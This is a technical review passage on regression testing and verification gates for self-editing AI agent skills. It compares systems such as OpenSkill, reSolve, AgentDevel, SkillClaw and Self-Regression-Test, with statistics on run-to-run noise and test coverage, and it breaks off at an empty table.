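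*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, June 2026) describes such a system. It assumes that the agent starts with a task and internet access, and never learns the right answer while it builds the skill. The agent first searches documentation, code repositories and other pages for knowledge to put in the skill. It then searches for facts that could serve as oracles. These include results that can be worked out by hand for small inputs, known properties of a dataset such as its number of rows, ways to check an answer with a different tool, and published examples with known results.

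A separate session then writes up to 60 tests from these facts, the task and the output files. As in CoEvoSkills, this session doesn't see the skill's code or the conversation that produced it. The second search also gives it evidence that neither session made up, which separating the sessions would not do on its own. If both sessions believed that a dataset had 10,000 rows but its documentation listed 12,000, a test based on the documentation could still be right.

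OpenSkill stops when its own tests pass or after three rounds of repair. If tests still fail, it uses the latest version anyway. When a failure seems to come from missing knowledge rather than a programming mistake, it runs another search before the next repair.

With Claude Opus 4.6, OpenSkill scored 43.6 percent on SkillsBench, against 25.5 percent without a skill and 44.5 percent with human-written skills. This gain of 18.1 points is less than half of CoEvoSkills' gain on the same benchmark with the same model. The hidden tests probably account for part of the difference, but CoEvoSkills also received background documents for each task and could make five times as many repairs.

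It is unclear how strictly OpenSkill excluded outside information. Yan and colleagues state in an appendix that the loop never runs the hidden tests while building a skill, but the same appendix mentions a single pass or fail result from those tests, which the system uses when prompting the verifier for deeper tests. If the loop did receive that result, the score overstates how well the method would work for an agent without hidden tests.

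Allowing more rounds of repair didn't help when generated tests were the only guide. On SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, OpenSkill scored 82.7 percent with up to three rounds, 79.9 percent with up to five and 78.0 percent with up to ten. Without any skill, the agent scored 81.6 percent. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, meaning that later revisions pass the generated tests without improving the skill. The differences are only a few points, so chance may explain some of them.

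The same benchmark shows more clearly how much the verifier adds. With neither internet search nor the verifier, the generated skills lowered the score to 74.5 percent, well below the score without any skill. Adding only search gave 80.6 percent, adding only the verifier gave 80.8 percent, and adding both gave 82.7 percent. The verifier therefore added 6.3 points without search but only 2.1 points with it. Much of what the tests caught seems to have resulted from missing knowledge that a search could also supply.

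### How often the generated tests were right

In CoEvoSkills, a skill that passed all its generated tests usually failed the hidden ones. With an average of 2.4 rounds over 85 tasks, skills passed every generated test and then faced the hidden tests about 204 times. They passed the hidden tests 75 times, or about 37 percent. This figure somewhat understates the verifier's accuracy, because a difficult task can contribute up to five failures, while an easy one contributes a single success and then leaves the loop.

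Yan and colleagues compared the verdicts for OpenSkill directly, with one verdict per task. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

| | Hidden tests passed | Hidden tests failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tests passed | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| Generated tests failed | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 41 | 43 | 84 |

The two kinds of test gave the same verdict on 51 of the 84 tasks, or 60.7 percent. Predicting failure for every task would have matched on 43, or 51 percent. The link between the two kinds of test is weak but probably real, since a result this strong would arise by chance only about 3.5 percent of the time.

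If OpenSkill had used its tests as a strict gate and saved only the skills that passed, it would have saved 25 of the 43 faulty skills and rejected eight of the 41 good ones. Faulty skills would still have made up 43 percent of those saved, compared with 51 percent of all the skills.

In the same data, a correct skill passed the generated tests with probability 33/41, or about 0.80, and a faulty one with probability 25/43, or about 0.58. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a skill is correct by 0.80/0.58, or about 1.4. If 80 of every 100 new skills were correct, a pass would raise the odds from 4 to 1 to about 5.5 to 1, so about 85 percent of the accepted skills would be correct. A failure is more informative, because it is about twice as likely for a faulty skill as for a correct one.

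Many of the 25 wrongly accepted skills were nearly right:

- Twelve passed most of the hidden tests, 81 percent on average, and failed on a few remaining cases.
- Eleven passed about half. Some of these produced files in the correct format with incorrect numbers in them.
- Two passed none. One concerned a search for similar chemicals and the other a translation of code from one language to another.

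How much a near miss matters depends on which test failed. A refund skill that handles five of six requests correctly would count as a near miss even if it refunded another customer's order on the sixth.

Of the eight good skills that failed, three passed between 89 and 97 percent of the generated tests and failed one or two that were too strict. For the other five, the verifier didn't produce a working test suite. These were mostly for unusual jobs, such as security patches and formal proofs, that didn't suit the standard Python test format. A gate could treat a broken test suite as missing evidence instead of as a failure, which would remove more than half of these errors.

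Yan and colleagues also checked whether the generated tests covered the same matters as the hidden ones. For each of the 135 hidden tests in 15 tasks, they asked a model judge whether at least one generated test had the same purpose. The judge found a match for 120 (89 percent). They conclude that the generated tests are good enough to control the process on their own, but the low agreement on verdicts is strong evidence against this. A test can have the right purpose but the wrong expected value or too loose a tolerance. In the astronomy example, the verifier tested the accuracy of the orbital period, but its tolerance was wide enough to accept the wrong answer.

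### Ranking skills and repeating the result

reSolve, from August 2026, gives generated tests a smaller role. The system writes four versions of a skill and tests each of them. It keeps the two that pass the largest share of their generated tests, writes two revisions of each, and repeats this step once, so it tries at most 12 versions. The benchmark's hidden tests decide when to stop.

reSolve's verifier can read the skill's files as well as the output, so it lacks the isolation that CoEvoSkills and OpenSkill use. The verifier also writes new tests for every version, so one version may score 0.9 on easy tests and another 0.8 on hard ones, and the scores do not show which is better. Liu and colleagues accept this and use the scores only to rank the versions.

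Even so, the ranking was useful. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, the full system scored 74.9 percent on 86 SkillsBench tasks, compared with 66.0 percent without the ranking. Generated tests may therefore be good enough to choose which of several drafts to keep working on, even if they are too unreliable to decide whether a skill is ready for use. A wrong choice wastes some effort, but the resulting skill can still be rejected by the hidden tests.

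reSolve also separates the agent that writes a skill from the agent that tries it out. After the first agent finishes, the system discards its conversation and its working files. A new agent receives only the skill folder and the original task in a clean environment. If the writer worked out an important step but left it out of the instructions, the new agent will probably fail and expose the gap.

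A single success with a new agent is still limited evidence. Liu and colleagues ran each finished skill three times, and the results differed between runs on 20 of 85 tasks. One was a heating and cooling task like the one that caused trouble for MUSE-Autoskill. The skill's controller took 50, 58.5 and 77.5 units of time to settle under different sensor noise, and the third run failed.

Putting more of the procedure into scripts made the results steadier. When agents used the evolved skills, 21 tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. Only three tasks varied this way when Liu and colleagues ran a saved script directly, without an agent to interpret the instructions. The direct runs scored 71.4 percent overall, not far below the full system. For a gate, a single test of a script is therefore more informative than a single test of written instructions, as long as later agents run the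 script unchanged.

In the main experiment, reSolve edited the human-written skill for each task. Liu and colleagues ran the original and edited versions three times on each task and kept the one that did better. When reSolve started from scratch, it scored 44.0 percent, compared with 30.6 percent without a skill and 60.1 percent with the human-written one.

| Skills in use | Successful runs out of 258 |
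|---|---|
| Human-written | 148 |
| Evolved | 169 |
| The better of the two for each task | 188 |

Of the 40 successful runs gained over the human-written skills, 19 came from being able to keep the old version. Some of those 19 may belong to the nine tasks for which the search produced no new skill, leaving the agent in the "evolved" condition without one. The rule also benefits from luck, because Liu and colleagues chose the better version using the same runs they reported as the final result. With only three runs per task, a skill can win by one success that it wouldn't repeat. Choosing the version on one set of runs and scoring it on another would give a fairer estimate.

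## AgentDevel and SkillClaw: running the old and new versions on the same tasks

The most direct way to find regressions is to run the old and new versions on the same tasks and list the tasks that used to succeed and now fail. AgentDevel, released in January 2026, does this on a set of development tasks and decides whether to accept an edit based on the individual results that changed. SkillClaw, from April 2026, makes a similar comparison every night for a skill repository that many users share. Neither system needs to write new tests for each edit, but both must separate the effects of an edit from an agent's normal variation between runs.

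### How AgentDevel decides on an edit

Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, treats an agent as a software product with a single line of releases. One edit can change the prompt, the code and the tool wrappers (the code that connects the agent to its tools), and the gate judges all these changes together. Each round works as follows:

1. The current agent attempts every case in a development set, and the system records its steps.
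2. Ordinary code, such as unit tests and format checks, scores the results where it can.
3. A model called the critic labels each failure by its symptom, such as a missing step or an invalid tool argument. It also decides between pass and fail when no code can.
4. A model writes and runs a script that counts the symptoms and picks out typical examples.
5. A model uses this report to write one candidate edit and states which symptoms it should fix.
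6. The edited agent attempts the same development set, and the gate accepts or discards the edit.

The critic receives the grading rules, the record of the run and any scores computed by code, but not the agent's prompt or code. It doesn't suggest causes or fixes.

The gate looks at cases that flipped. A pass-to-fail flip is a case that the old version passed and the new one fails, and a fail-to-pass flip is the reverse. Zhang turns the counts into two rates:

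regression rate = pass-to-fail flips / cases the old version passed

fix rate = fail-to-pass flips / cases the old version failed

Suppose the online shop has 100 stored refund requests and the old skill handles 70 of them correctly. An edit fixes 20 of the 30 failures but breaks 12 of the 70 working cases. The score rises from 70 to 78, so a gate that checks only this score would save the edit. The fix rate is 67 percent, but the regression rate is 17 percent, and the 12 broken cases may all be payments the shop should have refused.

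AgentDevel sets no universal threshold for either rate. Its gate weighs the regressions against the fixes and checks whether the fixes match the edit's stated purpose. The table shows six of the 11 rounds on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark.

| Round | Cases fixed | Cases broken | Regression rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | 0.6% | Accept |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 0.7% | Accept |
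| 3 | 42 | 28 | 4.0% | Reject |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | 2.1% | Reject |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.3% | Accept |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 0.4% | Reject |

The edit in round 3 would have raised the score by 14 cases, but the gate rejected it because it broke 28. Round 11 had a lower regression rate than round 2, but its edit broke more cases than it fixed. Other users of the method have to decide how many fixes justify a regression. For the refund skill, one payment on a stranger's order might outweigh ten corrected fees.

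### What the flip-based gate achieved

Zhang ran AgentDevel with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a separate test set once, after development had ended.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Starting agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Fixing software issues | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software issues | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| WebArena | Using websites | 17.0% | 35.5% |
| StableToolBench | Calling tools | 54.0% | 73.5% |

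The whole procedure produced these gains, and the starting agent may have been easy to improve. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), a minimal agent using the open model Devstral 2 solved 63.5 percent of SWE-bench Verified, more than twice the score of Zhang's final agent.

An experiment on WebArena isolates the gate by removing it. Zhang also tried showing the critic the agent's prompt and code.

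| | Full system | No flip-based gate | Critic sees prompt and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development score | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| Test score | 34.2% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Cases fixed | 214 | 230 | 205 |
| Cases broken | 18 | 95 | 40 |
| Regression rate | 3.1% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| Bad releases | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Without the gate, the accepted edits broke five times as many development cases. But the gate selects edits by their regressions on those same cases, so it was almost certain to do well on this measure. The count of "bad releases" has the same problem, because a bad release is an accepted edit whose regressions on the development set exceed a preset limit. On the test set, the agent did slightly better without the gate. Zhang reports only the overall score there, not how many tasks flipped between passing and failing, so we can't tell whether the gate also protects tasks it has never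 run.

The last column gives some direct evidence on isolation, which the CoEvoSkills experiments did not measure. Showing the critic the agent's internals raised the development score by 5 points, lowered the test score by 1.7 points and more than doubled the regression rate. This fits Zhang's explanation that the edits became too closely tailored to the development cases, although a 1.7-point drop in the test score is weak evidence.

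### Flips that happen by chance

An agent can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next without any edit. Suppose an unchanged prompt passes each case 90 percent of the time, independently on each run. The chance that a case passes the first time and fails the second is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, so two runs on 100 cases produce about nine pass-to-fail flips and about nine fail-to-pass flips. The overall score may barely change because the two kinds of flip cancel out.

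The number of pass-to-fail flips would usually fall between 4 and 15. A gate that allowed no flips would accept this unchanged prompt less than once in 10,000 attempts. A gate that allowed 15 would miss serious damage, because an edit that completely broke five of the cases would raise the expected number of flips from 9 to only about 13.

The expected number of pass-to-fail flips depends on how reliably the agent passes each case. A case that passes with probability *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*) to that number, which is highest when *p* is one half. An agent that always passes 80 cases and passes the other 20 half the time also averages 90 percent, but it produces only about five flips.

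Real agents can be much less steady than this. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an unchanged agent ran three times on 107 planning and optimisation tasks. It solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 every time. If two of the three runs are picked at random and compared, each of the 33 tasks with mixed results has a one-in-three chance of going from pass to fail. Comparing the agent with itself would therefore produce about 11 pass-to-fail flips, a regression rate of 31 to 44 percent. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents on a weaker model had mixed results across three runs on 30 to 36 percent of cases. One of those agents had scores ranging from 62 to 76 percent.

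AgentDevel's results on StableToolBench look far more repeatable. The current version passed about 700 cases, and accepted edits broke between two and five of them. If each case had passed only 90 percent of the time, chance would have broken about 70. Low noise is plausible there because the benchmark was designed for stable results. The same gate could behave very differently with a less predictable agent or less predictable tools.

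Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next token, doesn't solve the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the same agent's scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst runs, and varied by a similar amount at temperature zero. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

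A model judge adds its own variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points when two agents repeated all their tasks, and 0.95 and 0.79 points when the judge regraded fixed recordings. These changes in the overall score are small, but many individual tasks could still be switching between pass and fail.

### Repeated runs and paired tests

The obvious remedy is to run both versions several times, but a small regression takes many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about nine full runs of each version, or 9,000 task attempts. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs of each.

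*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) similarly estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in the pass rate on a single case takes about 100 attempts. With 50 cases and a cost of $5 to $15 per attempt, checking one edit would cost $25,000 to $75,000. This assumes the old version's pass rate is known. If the gate has to measure both rates, detecting a drop from 90 to 80 percent takes roughly 210 attempts with each version.

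Bhardwaj reduces the cost by checking the evidence after every attempt and stopping once it is strong enough. In experiments with cheaper agents, this cut the number of attempts by 78 percent, which would reduce the bill above to about $5,500 to $16,500. The system can also return "inconclusive" instead of a pass or fail, in which case a gate for a shared library could keep the old skill and collect more evidence.

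The gate could instead rerun only the cases that flipped, which takes less compute. The table shows how many unaffected cases the gate would wrongly flag and how often it would flag a case that the edit had damaged, assuming 100 cases that each pass 90 percent of the time before the edit.

| Rule for counting a regression | False alarms per 100 unaffected cases | Case now always fails | Case now passes half the time |
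|---|---|---|---|
| New version fails once | 9 | 90% | 45% |
| New version fails twice in a row | 0.9 | 90% | 23% |
| New version fails three times in a row | 0.09 | 90% | 11% |

When the edit does no harm, the last rule needs only about ten extra attempts across all 100 cases. It removes nearly all the false alarms and still catches complete failures, but it makes occasional failures harder to detect.

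A paired significance test, such as McNemar's test, checks whether chance could explain the difference between the two versions. It ignores cases with the same result in both versions and compares the number of fixes with the number of regressions. If an edit has no effect, each changed result is equally likely to be a fix or a regression. AgentDevel's first round had 38 fixes and four regressions, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than once in ten million times. Round 3, with 42 fixes and 28 regressions, is much less conclusive, since a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12 percent of the time. For round 10, which the gate accepted with five fixes and two regressions, the probability is 45 percent.

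This test compares the number of fixes with the number of regressions, so it can miss regressions that are offset by fixes. An edit that reliably fixed 28 cases and reliably broke 28 others would show no significant difference. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that the test also assumes each result would be the same on every run, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. Running each case more times cannot make up for having too few cases. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), two configurations attempted five tasks three times each, and a paired test gave a statistic of 2.41, below the 2.776 needed for significance with only five tasks.

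### Reusing the development set

AgentDevel's gate tests each edit on the same cases that guided it. The editing model may therefore write instructions that help only with those cases, and the gate will still count them as fixes. In the WebArena experiment, the full system ended at 78.5 percent on the development set and 34.2 percent on the test set. Zhang doesn't give the starting score on the development set, but a gap of 44 points strongly suggests overfitting unless the test tasks were much harder.

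Repeated selection also increases the chance of accepting an edit that scored higher only by luck. Suppose a prompt passes each of 100 cases 90 percent of the time, and the gate accepts any edit that gains at least five cases. The gate would accept an edit with no effect about 14 percent of the time. Over ten rounds of such edits, it would have about a 79 percent chance of accepting at least one.

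*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) measured this effect in 8,769 public runs from SkillsBench. Zhang and Long compared agents with and without a skill, usually with three runs of each. One rule they tested kept whichever option had scored higher, much as reSolve kept the better of two versions of a skill. The rule appeared to gain 5.5 points over always using the skill on the runs used to make the choice, but it lost 1.65 points on held-out runs.

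Apparent regressions shrink on new runs too. Zhang and Long selected the combinations of agent and task where the skill seemed to do harm. The average loss was 55.6 points on the runs used to select them and 6.9 points on held-back runs. Some of the harm was real, but three runs were too few to identify the affected tasks. Even when they pooled results from 18 agent configurations, they could reliably detect only losses above roughly 24 points on a task with three runs with the skill and three without.

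A gate can avoid much of this problem by hiding some cases from the editing model and using fresh runs for the final decision. AgentDevel holds back a test set but uses it only after the last round, so the test set can reveal overfitting without preventing the gate from accepting the edits that cause it.

### SkillClaw's nightly comparison

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that collects records from many users and groups them by the skills involved. Each night, a model reads the successes and failures for a skill and may refine the skill, create a new one or change nothing. The successes show the model which parts of the skill to preserve, which it would not learn from a single failure.

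The gate then selects relevant tasks from the day's use and runs both the old and the new skill on them. It uses idle user environments with the same tools, so the test conditions resemble normal use. A model compares the outcomes for success and stability. If it rates the new skill higher, every user receives that skill the next day. Otherwise, everyone keeps the old one.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the shared skills cannot get worse over time, because the gate accepts only improvements. That would follow only if every verdict were correct and the selected tasks covered every use of the skill. A day's tasks may not include a late refund, for example, and they are the same tasks that prompted the edit.

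The experiment simulated eight users over six days, with Qwen3-Max running the agents, writing the edits and comparing the results. The tasks came from WildClawBench, which has 60 tasks in six categories. Ma and colleagues report results for four of them. The table splits each gain by what happened the previous night.

| Category | Day 1 score | Day 6 score | Gain after an accepted edit | Gain after a night with no edit |
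|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 6.3 | 0 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.6% | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | 10.2 | 0 |
| Safety | 24.0% | 32.0% | 0 | 8.0 |

All of the safety gain and more than a third of the search gain followed a night when the system only retested the existing skills. The skills had not changed, so the most likely explanation is variation between runs or in the judging. With about ten tasks per category, a change of 8 points is less than one full task. The other gains followed real edits, but most are similar in size, so they are weak evidence too.

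The nightly verdicts show the same variation. The gate retested skills with no new text five times, accepting two and rejecting three. When there was new text, it accepted six updates and rejected 13. Ma and colleagues don't check these verdicts against an independent measure, so we don't know how many regressions the gate missed or how many rollbacks were false. They say the gate makes performance more stable, but they report no run without it.

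### Stored tasks and synthetic tests

SkillClaw's real tasks have a clear advantage over the synthetic test in Memento-Skills because they come from the people a bad edit would affect. These tasks include odd wording, missing files and changes of mind that a test writer might not think of.

But stored tasks reflect how often each kind of request occurs, so they can miss rare, high-stakes requests that a synthetic test could target. Stored tasks may also contain private data, and replaying them safely requires a copy of the original environment so that testing a refund skill, for example, doesn't pay customers again.

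*Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) recommends starting with synthetic scenarios and adding real ones as an agent gains users. It describes a Google tool that keeps the grader separate from whatever proposes the edit. In its example, a developer suspected that a travel agent ignored changes made mid-conversation. The tool generated 25 conversations with such changes and found that the agent ignored 21 percent of them. In three of the four failures, the agent had stored the new details correctly but gave the customer the old ones. After the developer approved three extra sentences in the prompt, the rate fell to 5 percent. The synthetic tests were useful because they targeted a specific suspicion, but a difference of about three cases could easily be chance.

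*SkillAudit* (2026), a system for assessing skills before installation, has a model read a skill and write three tasks based on what the skill is meant to do. A gate that generated its tests this way would have to use the old version of the skill as well as the new one, to cover anything the edit had removed.

### SkillAudit: paired runs without reference answers

Stored tasks often lack a correct answer to compare with. A different system also called SkillAudit, released in June 2026, tries to do without one (Gao, Chen and colleagues, *SKILLAUDIT*, 2026). It runs the same task with and without the candidate skill, and a set of model judges compares the two records. The judges check whether the agent followed the skill, whether its output files meet the stated requirements and whether the skill improved on the run without it. They also link each problem to a passage in the skill, so that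 the editing model has a specific passage to revise.

The comparison ends in one of three verdicts: the skill helped, hurt or made no difference. If even one judge reports harm, the system undoes the edit. This makes it less likely to miss a regression but more likely to undo a harmless edit. If 12 independent judges each reported false harm 2 percent of the time, the system would undo about a fifth of harmless edits.

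The system also writes a checking script from the task description before editing begins. The script checks, for example, that a file exists, that its format is right and that a value matches one recomputed from the input data. It is a frozen suite, so the judges can't gradually relax these requirements between rounds.

The paired runs compare the new skill with no skill, not with the previous version. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) describes the same kind of comparison for 58 skills in commercial use, and the comparison can run automatically whenever a developer proposes a change. It is good for finding skills that do more harm than good, but it can miss a regression. If an agent handled two of six refund requests correctly with no skill, five with the old skill and three with the edited one, the edited skill would look helpful even though it did worse than the old one. In Gao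 and colleagues' system, only the fixed script and a list of protected passages guard against such regressions.

Gao and colleagues tested the system on 89 SkillsBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. The average score was 40.9 percent without skills, 56.7 percent with the original human-written skills and 73.9 percent with the edited ones. Editing never used the benchmark's hidden tests. The edited skill matched or beat the original on 54 of the 59 tasks where the original scored at least half marks. On three other tasks, the agent succeeded without a skill, failed with the original one and succeeded again with the edited one. As with CoEvoSkills, these scores come from the tasks used during editing.

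The method worked less well when an error left no visible trace. One task asked the agent to repair a security flaw in a database program called Druid. The system could check that a patch file existed and that the program compiled, but not that the patch blocked the attack. The system cut the skill down to little more than the visible requirements, and removed the information about where in the code the fix belonged. The refund skill's eligibility rules are at similar risk, because a payment made on the wrong order produces the same kind of record as a correct one.

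## Self-Regression-Test: a test suite kept with each skill

Memento-Skills writes a new test for each edit, and SkillClaw reruns the tasks its users brought that day. Self-Regression-Test, released in November 2026, keeps a small test suite with each skill and runs it on every later edit. Yi and colleagues build the tests from the skill's own successes and failures, so an edit has to preserve behaviour that earlier tasks relied on, even if the task that prompted the edit never used it. The method checks edits proposed by other systems before they enter the library.

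### From past runs to eight tests

For each skill, the system stores up to 64 past runs. Each record contains the request, every tool call, the final answer, the skill version and a verdict on whether the run succeeded. If a skill has more than 64 runs, the system keeps a uniform random sample of them. At the start of the experiments, 41 percent of skills had fewer than 64 runs.

A model reads the skill and its stored runs and writes eight tests. Each consists of a reworded version of a past request, a check and a severity label, which is either "critical" or "warn". There are three kinds of check:

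- **Outcome checks** compare the final result with that of an earlier successful run. For the refund skill, an ordinary return of a €200 item must end in a €200 refund.
- **Trace checks** look at the steps the agent took. The agent might have to look up who owns an order before it calls the payment tool.
- **Negative checks** forbid a pattern from a failed run. After the complaint about the restocking fee, a check might forbid a full refund on any item that carries a fee.

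Ordinary code decides as many checks as possible. When an outcome check depends on meaning, five model judges from three model families vote and the majority decides. Trace checks help with errors that don't show in the output, such as a refund on a stranger's order, because they can detect that the agent never looked up the order's owner.

The tests can only protect behaviour that appears in the stored runs. If one refund request in 100 concerns a late purchase, a random sample of 64 runs includes at least one such request with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47 percent. Even then, the behaviour is tested only if the model bases one of its eight tests on that run. Storing more runs helped up to a point. In one setting, the agent's score on old tasks fell during the experiment by 10.4 points when each skill had eight stored runs, by 7.3 with 64 and by 7.2 with 128.

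### How the gate decides

When an editing model proposes a change, the gate works as follows:

1. The agent attempts all eight test requests with the edited skill.
2. If every check passes, the gate saves the edit.
3. If critical failures make up more than half of the suite, the gate rejects the edit and keeps the old version.
4. Otherwise, the gate returns the edit for repair, along with the failed request, the expected behaviour and what the agent did instead.
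5. The repaired version faces the same eight tests. If any check still fails after three repairs, the gate rejects the edit.

A failed "warn" check blocks an edit just as a failed "critical" one does. The severity labels only affect whether the gate allows a repair. With eight tests, the gate rejects an edit immediately only if at least five critical checks fail, so it can never do so when the suite has four or fewer critical checks. If the edited refund skill failed only the test about a stranger's order, the gate would send it back for repair. This is sensible because the fee calculation is worth keeping and the editor only has to restore the paragraph on eligibility.

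Yi and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a skill for searching documents. The skill retrieves passages, runs a helper script that removes duplicates, and ranks the rest with BM25, a formula based on matching words. An edit replaces BM25 with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query together with each passage and ranks the passages better. But the edit also drops the call to the helper script.

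The outcome checks pass when a search returns no duplicates, because the final answers stay the same. A trace check requires the agent to remove duplicates before ranking, and fails on a search where copies of one passage fill the top places. The gate sends this search back to the editor along with the missing step. The first repair restores the helper and keeps the new ranking method, and the gate saves it once all eight tests pass. With only outcome checks, the gate could have saved the faulty version, and rejecting the edit without returning it for repair would have lost the better ranking.

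### Results in twelve settings

Yi and colleagues combined the gate with four systems that propose edits, including CoEvoSkills, and tested each combination on three benchmarks. Each run started with a skill library built from old tasks, and then 600 or 1,000 rounds of new tasks prompted edits to it. Retained accuracy is the final score on 400 or 500 old tasks that the editing process never used. Adaptation accuracy is the score on new tasks, and erosion is the drop in the score on old ones. The table shows averages across the four editing systems.

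| Benchmark | Retained accuracy, no gate | Retained accuracy, gate | Adaptation accuracy, no gate | Adaptation accuracy, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong AgentBench | 49.2% | 59.9% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| SealQA | 23.3% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 38.6% |
| OfficeQA Pro | 55.4% | 63.9% | 67.6% | 66.7% |

Across the twelve settings, the gate raised retained accuracy by 8.3 to 11.4 points and lowered adaptation accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Both sides of each comparison received the same proposed edits, so the difference comes from the gate. This is much better evidence than AgentDevel's, because AgentDevel counted regressions on the same cases its gate used to select edits.

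To compare methods with a single number, Yi and colleagues use a score called CPI:

CPI = retained accuracy + λ × adaptation accuracy.

The weight λ, normally set to 1, is the value of a point on new tasks relative to a point on old ones. On Lifelong AgentBench with SkillRL, one of the four editing systems, the gate raised CPI from 47.6 + 62.4 = 110.0 to 59.0 + 60.9 = 119.9. Retention rose by 11.4 points and adaptation fell by 1.5, so the gate raises CPI unless λ is above 7.6.

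The next table compares the gate with other ways of protecting old skills in the same setting. Replay reuses old tasks while the library changes. CPE, from Yu and colleagues, makes the editor preserve features of the original.

| Method | Erosion (points) | Adaptation accuracy | CPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.7 | 62.4% | 110.0 |
| Replay | 13.1 | 58.5% | 113.0 |
| CPE, mild | 11.2 | 56.6% | 113.2 |
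| CPE, strong | 7.9 | 49.1% | 108.7 |
| Self-Regression-Test | 7.3 | 60.9% | 119.9 |

Strong CPE protected old tasks almost as well, but it lowered adaptation by 13 points because it restricts all changes, including harmless ones. The gate blocks only edits that fail a test. Averaged over six settings, it saved 75 percent of proposed edits immediately, sent 17 percent for repair and rejected 8 percent outright. About three quarters of the repairs succeeded, so it discarded 12 percent of edits in total.

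Yi and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time in the SkillRL setting. Without repairs, the gate discarded 29 percent of edits and adaptation fell to 57.7 percent, but erosion hardly changed. So the repairs mainly save useful edits, while the tests prevent most of the damage. Without negative checks, erosion rose from 7.3 to 11.4 points. Requiring outcome checks to match the old answer exactly reduced erosion slightly, to 6.9 points, but the gate then discarded a third of all edits and adaptation dropped to 54.1 percent.

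The gate added 14 percent to the running time in the default setting and between 11.4 and 16.4 percent across all twelve settings. Running the tests took nearly half the extra time, and the judges' votes took more than a quarter.

### Stored tests compared with new ones

A gate could write new tests from the stored runs for every edit instead of reusing stored tests. Yi and colleagues compared the two approaches, again with SkillRL on Lifelong AgentBench, using the same edits and repair procedure. Because writing tests takes time, a gate that wrote new ones could run only four per edit in the time it took to run eight stored ones.

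| Tests | Erosion (points) | Adaptation accuracy | CPI | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight stored tests | 7.3 | 60.9% | 119.9 | 14.0% |
| Four new tests per edit | 8.9 | 60.4% | 117.8 | 14.0% |
| Eight new tests per edit | 7.1 | 60.8% | 120.0 | 23.1% |

At equal cost, stored tests reduced erosion by 1.6 points and raised CPI by 2.1 points compared with new tests. The CPI gain ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 points across six settings. But eight new tests worked as well as eight stored ones, so storing tests helps mostly by lowering their cost. Yi and colleagues attribute the gain to persistence rather than extra verification, yet at equal cost the gate with stored tests ran twice as many tests.

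Keeping the tests fixed also helps during repairs. The next table shows how often edits that the gate saved still made the agent worse on held-out old tasks.

| Tests used during repair | Repaired edits that regressed | All saved edits that regressed |
|---|---|---|
| The same frozen suite | 9% | 6.0% |
| New tests from past runs at each attempt | 13% | 6.8% |
| New tests based on the edited skill | 24% | 8.9% |

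Writing new tests for each attempt gives a faulty edit another chance to pass, because the new suite may be easier. If the test writer also sees the edited skill, it may not test behaviour that the edit removed, such as the refund skill's eligibility rules. CoEvoSkills also freezes its suite during repairs, and these results suggest that doing so is worthwhile.

The difference between 9 and 24 percent is convincing, but the difference between 9 and 13 percent is less so. If this comparison used 300 proposed edits with each of five random seeds, as the related experiments did, each version of the gate saved about 200 repaired edits, and a four-point gap could easily be chance. The table also implies that about 5 percent of edits that passed on the first attempt caused a regression, so edits that need repair are riskier even with a frozen suite.

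### The coverage bound and the measured losses

Yi and colleagues give a limit on how much harm an accepted edit can do. Suppose the agent scores between 0 and 1 on each old task that depends on a skill. A task is covered if passing the tests guarantees that its score doesn't fall. If Cov is the share of these tasks that are covered, the average loss per task from an accepted edit is at most 1 − Cov.

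*Proof.* Let *d* be a task's old score minus its new score. Then *d* ≤ 0 for every covered task and *d* ≤ 1 for every other task, so the average of *d* over all *n* tasks is at most (0 × *n*Cov + 1 × *n*(1 − Cov))/*n* = 1 − Cov.

With 86 percent coverage, the average score can fall by at most 14 points. If the guarantee fails on a covered task with probability up to ε, the expected loss is at most 1 − Cov + ε·Cov, or about 20 points when ε is 7 percent.

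The limit of 1 − Cov also holds for a series of edits if the covered tasks stay the same, because covered tasks never lose anything and an uncovered task can lose at most one point in total. But the system sometimes replaces its tests, which changes the covered tasks, and losses from different periods can add up.

In practice, no one can check which tasks meet the strict definition, so Yi and colleagues count a task as covered if it belongs to the same group of similar behaviours as a test request. They measured what happened to old tasks after each accepted edit to a single skill.

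| | Covered tasks | Uncovered tasks |
|---|---|---|
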